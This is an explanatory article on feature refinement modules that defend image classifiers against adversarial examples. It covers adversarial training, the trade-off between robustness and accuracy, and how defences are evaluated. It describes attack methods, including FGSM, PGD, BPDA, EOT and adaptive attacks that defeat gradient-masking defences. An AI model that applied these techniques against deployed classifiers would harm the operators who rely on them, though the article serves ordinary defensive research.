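# Feature refinement modules as a defence for image classifiers, and what they cost in clean accuracy

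## What is a feature refinement module, and what should it protect against?

A feature refinement module is a component inside an image classifier that filters, repairs or rescales the network's intermediate results before the classifier assigns a label. Researchers build these modules mainly to defend against adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier return the wrong label. Some modules may also help with common corruptions, which are non-adversarial damage such as sensor noise, blur, fog or compression. A module that dampens or discards information can also remove something the classifier needs, so the defence may reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

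### One image on its way through a classifier

CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark in this field, is a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, with 3,072 values in all. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over these grids. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Each new grid is a channel, the whole stack is a feature map, and a single number in a grid is an activation. The next layer does the same to the feature map, and so on through the network.

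Along the way, pooling makes the grids smaller. A network for handwritten digits that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained shows the pattern in miniature. It has a layer of 32 filters and a layer of 64, each followed by a step that keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring activations, and then a layer of 1,024 units. ResNet-18, a deeper network common in tests of these modules, has four blocks of layers and ends, in its usual CIFAR-10 version, with 512 channels of only 4 by 4 activations. Global average pooling replaces each channel by its mean. A last layer turns the 512 means into ten class scores, s₁ to s₁₀, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

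pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The classifier picks the class with the largest one.

A module can sit between any two of these layers if it returns a feature map of the same size as the one it received. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places its module, A3, after the fourth block of ResNet-18, just before the averaging. Channels at that depth tend to respond to large patterns closely tied to the class. A module after the first block would work on features that are still close to the original image.

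### Why an attack is not just noise

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of pixel shifts that an attacker chooses based on what the network computes, whereas random noise is unrelated to that computation. The two can be equal in size but very different in effect, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a single weighted sum to show why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a unit computes w·x, a perturbation η changes the result by w·η. An attacker who can move each of n inputs by at most ε chooses η = ε · sign(w). Every input then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random shifts are as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, so their expected effect is zero. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, random shifts of ±ε typically move the sum by about εm√n, roughly 1/55 as much as the attacker's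 perturbation does.

Training on random noise therefore does little to protect a network against an attack. In experiments on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adding random noise to the training images left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10 to test an earlier method that trains a network to give stable predictions under Gaussian noise. The network correctly classified 94.64% of clean images but only 0.15% of attacked ones.

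Some evidence counts against the weighted sum as a theory of real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests its main assumption, that a network behaves like one linear function near an image. The original and attacked images lay in different linear regions, with more bends along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The weighted sum is still a fair explanation of why direction matters so much more than size, and the results on noise training don't depend on the theory.

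### What the attacker may do

Nobody can judge a defence without first fixing the attacker's powers. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation δ by its largest single entry:

maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each red, green or blue value by up to eight steps in either direction, and may move all 3,072 at once. The size of this budget matters because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could identify. The budget does not cover rotations, translations or deformations of the picture, so a good score within it is no evidence of robustness to them.

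Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's full architecture and weights, including those of any refinement module. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows less and often crafts the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it will transfer to the target model.

White-box access is valuable because it gives the attacker gradients. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ assigns the true class y of image x a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL states how the loss would change if each pixel moved a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the entire budget in one step:

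x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps. Because the loss surface curves, small steps can find perturbations that one large step misses.

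### Adversarial training

The most direct answer to such attacks is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues put this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over the data. In practice, a PGD attack approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, the procedure attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It attacks the updated network afresh for the next batch. A classical theorem guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues say the procedure typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

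The attack inside the loop has to be a good one. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM at large budgets, the network fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD at all. With PGD in the loop (seven steps), a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
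| FGSM | the network under attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network under attack | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network under attack | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training had already lowered clean accuracy by about eight points before anyone added a module. The bottom row comes from a weak test, in which the attacker uses the wrong substitute network and barely lowers the model's accuracy. Reporting only that figure would make the model look nearly invulnerable.

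TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, is one of two variants of adversarial training that recur in tests of refinement modules. It applies the ordinary loss to the clean image and adds a penalty for any gap between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. The attack used in training maximises that gap without using the true label, and a weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

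*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART, which keeps a loss on the attacked image, somewhat sharpened, and adds the same kind of penalty multiplied by 1 − pᵧ(x), where pᵧ(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image. The penalty therefore counts most for images that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

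### Clean and robust accuracy

If a classifier labels 85 of 100 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 85%. If an attacker then alters every image within the budget and 44 are still labelled correctly, its robust accuracy is 44%. Of the 56 errors, 15 were present before the attack and the attack caused the other 41. Zhang and colleagues divide robust error in the same way, into the error on clean images and a "boundary error" for images that are classified correctly but lie too close to the border with another class. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker's budget also allows leaving an image unchanged.

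The invented figures are close to real ones. Gonçalves and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a refinement module and measured 85.04% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD-20 and 44.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. A robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the attack is named. Even then, it is only an upper bound, because a better attack may cause the network to misclassify more images. The gap between measured and true robustness is widest under gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

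### What a module computes

Let z be the feature map that arrives at the module. Most designs combine z with a learned function g of z itself, by addition or by multiplication:

z′ = z + g(z)  or  z′ = z · g(z)

Because g depends on z, the module can dampen a channel for one image and leave it unchanged for another. If g were a fixed multiplier for each channel, the module would only be an extra set of weights, which the next layer could absorb. The feature map passes through unchanged where g is zero in the sum, or one in the product. In principle, then, a module could act on attacked images and leave clean ones unchanged.

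Some designs dampen features on clean images as well as attacked ones. A3, by Gonçalves and colleagues, uses the product form z · [1 − Scale], with Scale between 0 and 1 for each channel. A learned mask divides the channels into two groups, and the shares of their activations that the two groups keep add up to one by construction. A3 therefore always dampens at least one group.

The designs fall into four groups according to what they do to the feature map. Smoothing modules treat the perturbation as noise inside the network and average it away. Xie and colleagues' feature denoising block filters each activation together with others across the map, then applies a 1-by-1 convolution. A later module, FPCM, adjusts the balance of low and high frequencies. Modules in a second group, such as CAS and CIFS, suppress particular channels, which they select separately for each image. They are based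 on the observation that non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse, are often concentrated in certain channels.

Repair and rescaling belong in one group because both keep the suspect features. FSR separates the robust part of the feature map from the rest, then passes the rest through a small additional network that tries to recover useful information from it. FTA2C builds on this by aligning the features of clean and attacked images. A3 has no repair network and only changes magnitudes. EMFF, which estimates how uncertain the features are at several layers and refines them accordingly, could count as either repair or rescaling. The last group consists of filters added to a trained model without retraining it. These provide clearer evidence of a filter's effect, because the trained weights stay the same and any difference in accuracy must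 come from the filter.

That inference is harder for the trained modules, because most come with their own training losses, which change the weights of the whole network as well as those of the module. A fair test must at least include a comparison with the same network, given the same training but no module. Differences in size can confound even that comparison. ResNet-18 has 11.17 million parameters. A3 adds 0.27 million, while FTA2C adds 10.71 million, which nearly doubles the network. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstand attacks better under the same adversarial training, so part of a large module's gain could come from added capacity alone.

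### Refining features is not cleaning the picture

An older defence cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Wang and colleagues class this input denoising as pre-processing, separate from methods that make the network itself robust. Because an input cleaner takes in a picture and returns a picture, it can be placed in front of any classifier, but it has to separate perturbation from content using three colour channels. A refinement module works on features the network has already extracted, with up to 512 channels in the ship example, and is usually trained together with the layers around it.

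Working inside the network gives the module more information, but also a harder disturbance to remove. The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but doesn't directly limit the change to an activation, which can grow from layer to layer. Gonçalves and colleagues note that attacks often produce large spikes in activations. The module's position also doesn't hide it from a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients through it as through any other layer and choose a perturbation that accounts for its response.

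## Why might robustness cost accuracy on clean images?

Some of the patterns that help a classifier on ordinary images are easy for an attacker to reverse. A classifier that ignores them is harder to fool but has less evidence to use on clean images. This is the usual explanation for why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. If it is right, a refinement module that filters out the same patterns will cause a similar loss. Other researchers attribute the loss to limited data and imperfect training methods, in which case a better module or training procedure could avoid much of it.

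### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the argument precise with an artificial task. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ ~ N(ηy, 1)

The second line means that every weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Let p be 0.95, d be 900 and η be 0.1. The sign of the strong feature then gives the right class 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature does so only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 weak features still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ is the cumulative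 normal distribution.

Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.2. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the attack can't change its sign. But the attacker can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y. The accuracy of a classifier that uses this average then drops to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, which is nearly five points less than the averaging classifier scores on clean inputs.

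A filter could also keep part of the weak evidence. Write s for the sign of the strong feature and a for the average of the weak ones, and classify by the sign of w·s + a, where w is a chosen weight. Take w = 0.05. On clean inputs where the strong feature is right, the mean of the score is 0.15 on the correct side, or 4.5 standard deviations, and the classifier almost never errs. Where the strong feature is wrong, the mean is still 0.05 on the correct side, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the classifier is right 93.32% of the time. Overall clean accuracy is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9332, or 99.67%. After the attack, the classifier is right only 6.68% of the time when the strong feature is right and almost never otherwise, which makes 6.35% overall. The same calculation for other weights gives:

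| Weight on the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 | Theoretical limit after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak average only) | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.56% |
| 0.05 | 99.67% | 6.35% | 6.35% |
| 0.10 | 97.50% | 47.50% | 47.50% |
| 0.15 | 95.33% | 88.65% | 88.65% |
| Strong feature only | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% |

Changing the weight w shifts the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack but does not remove the trade-off. Training only for clean accuracy would settle near w = 0.016, which gives 99.95% accuracy on clean inputs and about 0.6% under attack.

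### Could a filter that reacts to each input escape?

The weighted vote is already such a filter. The weak average decides the class when its magnitude is larger than w. When it is smaller, the strong feature decides and the weak features have no effect on the result.

More elaborate gates run into the theorem behind the table's last column. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

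p / (1 − p) · δ

if the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can't exceed 19% under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can't exceed 76%. A refinement module and the layers around it together form one function from input to label, so the theorem covers them however the module works inside.

The reason is that a shift of 2η gives the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so no test on the weak features can detect the attack. After the attack, 95% of class +1 inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that follow the distribution of class −1. So do the 5% of clean class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can't distinguish these two groups, so it must give both the same answer. Answering +1 gains 19 points of accuracy on attacked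 inputs for every point lost on clean ones. The votes with weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 reach the limit, to the precision shown, so no other filter could beat them at the same clean accuracy.

The attack in this proof always uses the same shift, so it requires no knowledge of the filter. Knowing about the filter helps if the attacker would otherwise choose too small a shift. An attacker who considers only the unfiltered average might shift each weak feature by 0.1, which is enough to reduce that classifier to guessing. Against the gate with w = 0.05, this attack leaves the weak average near zero, so the strong feature decides most cases and accuracy is 89%. That figure is only a result of the weak attack, since an attacker who knows about the gate uses the full 0.2 and brings accuracy down to 6.35%.

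The trade-off depends on the assumptions. If the strong feature were always right, using it alone would give 100% accuracy with or without an attack. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.05, the weak average would still be right 93.3% of the time under attack, and adding more weak features of the same quality would bring that figure closer to 100%.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. As the researchers added more features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This second experiment tests filtering almost in isolation, because it involved no adversarial training, but a linear model of digits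 is far simpler than the networks that use refinement modules.

### Robust and non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether photographs contain anything like the weak features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

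E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ > 0

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature satisfies only the first condition. In the worked example, each weak feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the label, which the attacker changes to −0.1. The sign of the strong feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label before and after the attack.

In one experiment, they trained a network on images that look mislabelled to a person, such as dogs labelled as cats. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A new network trained on these images got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images right when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing.

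A little robust information might leak into the random version, because the perturbation can also nudge robust features towards the target. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which all images of a given class received the same wrong label. The robust features in this training set consistently point to the wrong answer, so learning them lowers accuracy on the test images. The network still reached 43.7% on those images, so what it learned from the perturbations was informative about real images.

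A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. The result should contain mainly what the robust network uses. They made a control set in the same way with an ordinary network, and then trained new networks on both sets without any adversarial training. The budgets here use the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

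| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The ten-point fall from 95.25% to 85.40% can't all be due to giving up non-robust features, because the control lost 7.6 points while staying just as vulnerable. Most of the fall probably comes from the way the researchers rebuilt the images. The 63.3% is the accuracy non-robust features can give on their own, so it is also weak evidence of how much they add for a classifier that already uses the robust ones.

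Later work weakens the claim about robustness more than the claim about usefulness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the training on "robust" images and finds 2.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. If that budget limits the change to each pixel value, as is usual, it allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, so the test is much harder than the original. Even so, removing non-robust features from the data doesn't replace adversarial training.

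The same work separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which don't. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that such bugs could exist, and cite examples built by Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. A refinement module that blocks a bug need not reduce clean accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) presents evidence that non-robust features are useful in medical images as well as everyday photographs, and uses TRADES to train models that rely mainly on robust features.

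### What adversarial training removes

On Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training stops a network from using certain features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that it keeps nearly all the features and cleans each one. They prove this for a two-layer network on artificial data of the form

x = Mz + ξ

where M is a large dictionary of patterns, z sets how much of each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Most entries of z are zero, so an input contains only a few patterns. Each step of ordinary training moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. Over many steps the neuron acquires a large weight on the pattern it has come to detect, along with tiny weights on a great many others. Allen-Zhu and Li call these tiny weights a "dense mixture".

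The mixture has almost no effect on a clean input, because few of its patterns are present. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, and the tiny contributions add up, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. The proof holds even with infinitely many training examples, because the mixture comes from gradient descent on this kind of data. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the main part of the neuron's weights intact.

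If this account is correct, most neurons' weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or more. Their similarity to other neurons or to the random starting weights should be below about 0.2. Allen-Zhu and Li report this pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34. However, they started adversarial training from the ordinary network's weights, which makes a high similarity more likely whether or not the account is correct.

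In the theory, purification doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and the network ends up almost perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. In the ResNet-34 experiment, the ordinary networks had clean accuracy above 80% and robust accuracy of 0%, while the purified networks were reported to have clean accuracy above 65% and robust accuracy above 42%. Purification may explain where much of the vulnerability comes from, but it doesn't explain why real networks lose clean accuracy when they become more robust.

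*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) returns to the idea that training drops whole features. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In models trained to reproduce their input features, adversarial training systematically dropped the non-robust ones. The paper's hypothesis, which still covers only simple models, is that this happens because each feature the attacker flips adds to the loss and because non-robust features interfere more with the others. The non-robust features' total interference lay between 0 and 2, while that of the remaining features clustered near −1.

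The two accounts imply different module designs. If fragile features occupy their own channels, a module can switch those channels off and leave the rest alone. If the fragile part is a small component of every channel, switching off a channel discards mostly good information, so the module would have to alter the channel's contents instead. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers can be accurate but not robust on their task, because they cannot set faint signals to zero. This supports some kind of nonlinear filtering, though ordinary layers with suitable thresholds can already do it.

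### Is the loss unavoidable?

A trade-off can also arise without any weak features, if the classes are too close together. Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into clean error and boundary error, illustrate this with points on a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into stripes as wide as the maximum distance the attacker can move a point, and label the stripes alternately +1 and −1. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but its boundary error is 100% because the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no boundary error because it has no decision boundary. Its clean error and robust error are both 50%, which is the lowest robust error possible in this example.

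Measurements with TRADES on real images show a milder form of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the penalty for boundary error. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.53% to 44.68%, a gain of about four points for each point lost. From 1 to 5, clean accuracy fell another 5.3 points and robust accuracy rose only 6.0. On handwritten digits, with a smaller network and a different perturbation budget, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights. This unevenness could come from the images themselves or from how the networks learn.

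Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images resemble the stripes. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image of another class. The smallest such distance was 0.212 in the L-infinity norm, so any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by at most eight steps can't make two such images identical, even by changing both. Test images were at least 0.220 from training images of another class. The classes in three other data sets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

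Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists if the classes are separated. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class is still the nearest, although another class could tie with it if the perturbation is exactly r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification.

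The measurements don't establish this conclusion, because the theorem covers every image a class could contain and the distances are only between images in the data sets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the worked example, any two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one weak feature. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can close a gap of only 0.4, so the sample easily passes the separation test. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from the same source. Yang and colleagues rightly point out that this distribution isn't truly separated, since normal distributions have no outer edge, but this can't be seen from a finite sample. The argument of Tsipras and colleagues depends on how far apart the classes are on average in each weak feature, which distances between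 individual images don't measure.

A simpler argument suggests that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that people cannot see the perturbations, so they already classify clean and attacked images equally well. Tsipras and colleagues argue, however, that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile patterns that people don't pick up. A classifier as robust as a person might then be no more accurate than a person on those tasks.

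There is stronger evidence that current training methods cause part of the loss. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.51% and 43.51% of the corresponding test images. The network was evidently large enough to be both accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but this didn't carry over to new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables units during training, narrowed the gap. With one setting of TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 46.63% to 49.01%. The two could not have risen together if there had been a strict trade-off at that point. With ordinary adversarial training, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

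Raghunathan and colleagues explain how limited data can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust solution exists. Their model is linear regression without noise, in which the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. If the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original data contain no information about either, the learner sets both to 0. Adding one correct example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1, changes both weights to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. The added example makes the predictions worse because it isn't enough to determine both weights. Attacked copies of training images can have the same effect, which disappears with enough data.

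On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Extra unlabelled images also cut the gap, from 7.9 to 4.6 points, when both kinds of training could use them. Tsipras and colleagues had instead reported that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images but began to reduce it as the set grew, a trend that was clearest on handwritten digits.

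The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, if the attacker is weak, the gap widens with more data and then closes. If the attacker is strong enough to make one class genuinely resemble another, the gap never closes. Neither experiment can show which case applies to photographs, because the gap remained even with the largest training sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, does not settle this either. It says only that the trade-off occurs for some distributions, and illustrates it with one robust feature and many fragile ones.

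How much clean accuracy a refinement module can recover depends on how much of the loss comes from each source. No module can recover accuracy that depends on patterns the attacker can completely reverse. A module might recover some of the accuracy that networks lose by generalising poorly from attacked training images. The dropout results suggest that this poor generalisation accounts for at least a point or two of the loss on CIFAR-10.

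## How are these defences tested, and which ones failed?

Testing with PGD overestimates robust accuracy whenever the attack misses adversarial examples. Filters make PGD more likely to miss them, because an operation that removes a perturbation from a feature map can also remove the gradient that guides the attack. Many defences have shown high robust accuracy for this reason, then lost nearly all of it under a better attack.

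### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking can raise measured robust accuracy without removing any adversarial examples. In its simplest form, it is caused by saturated values. For example, multiplying all ten class scores of a trained network by 100 leaves their ranking unchanged, so every image, clean or attacked, gets the same label as before. But a true class that led the runner-up by 3 points now leads by 300, and the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

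Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can mask gradients:

- A step such as rounding is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points, so its derivative is zero or undefined.
- A random step produces a different gradient on each run, and any single one may point in a useless direction.
- A defence that adjusts the image repeatedly before classifying it behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode.

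They re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

### Getting round a blocked gradient

For steps with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence, including the blocked step, and replaces that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If a filter g returns something close to its input, the identity function will do as the approximation. The gradient of the defended classifier f(g(x)) is then roughly the gradient of f alone, taken at the filtered image:

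∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. In the experiments, using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros on a ten-level scale. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% figure is well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

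For random steps, the remedy is to average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the defence n times with fresh random draws r₁ to rₙ and uses the mean gradient:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

When an attacker averages the gradient over n runs, the random errors partly cancel, and the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. With enough runs, the attacker can therefore get a usable gradient from a defence that looks unpredictable in a single run.

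An attacker can also attack a model without using its gradients. Score-based attacks try small changes and watch the class scores, while decision-based attacks need only the final label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run until they converge. By their estimate, even the best attacks transferred from a separately trained network typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. Transferred attacks are strong when the attacker can build a nearly identical copy of the model that is easier to attack.

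### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the defence's details are fixed. By 2020 nearly every new defence had been tested with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The re-tests needed no new techniques, and the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

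One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, shows why BPDA and EOT are not enough on their own. It detects adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the class scores move. The original evaluation had combined PGD with EOT, and the defence still claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. PGD pushes the wrong class's score as high as it can, however, and the detector picks up this abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

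‖ s(x′) − s(xₜ) ‖²

where s is the vector of class scores. The attacked image then looks to the detector like a normal member of the wrong class. This fooled the classifier every time and cut detection to 17%, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. Adding EOT to the new goal brought it to 0%. The same method can target any internal layer, which makes it an obvious test for a module that tries to recognise suspicious features.

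They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Most refinement modules use adversarial training too, so a module that hides gradients from the training attack can make the model less robust than adversarial training without the module.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few researchers will design a good attack against their own defence, so a fixed test is useful as a minimum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It has four parts:

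- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses only the class scores, with 5,000 queries per image.

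The DLR loss is there because of saturation. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = − (s_y − max s_i) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

where s_y is the score of the true class, the maximum runs over all other classes, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the three leading scores are 10, 7 and 4, with the true class first, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the trick with the class scores no longer works.

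An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% of images correct but succeed on entirely different images. The average accuracy is 60%, but only 20% of images survive both.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. These rules roughly exclude the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues describe, and so exclude the defences on which AutoAttack is least reliable. A module made of ordinary deterministic layers meets all three rules, but its gradients may still be misleading, since a gradient can be far from zero and point in the wrong direction.

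### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

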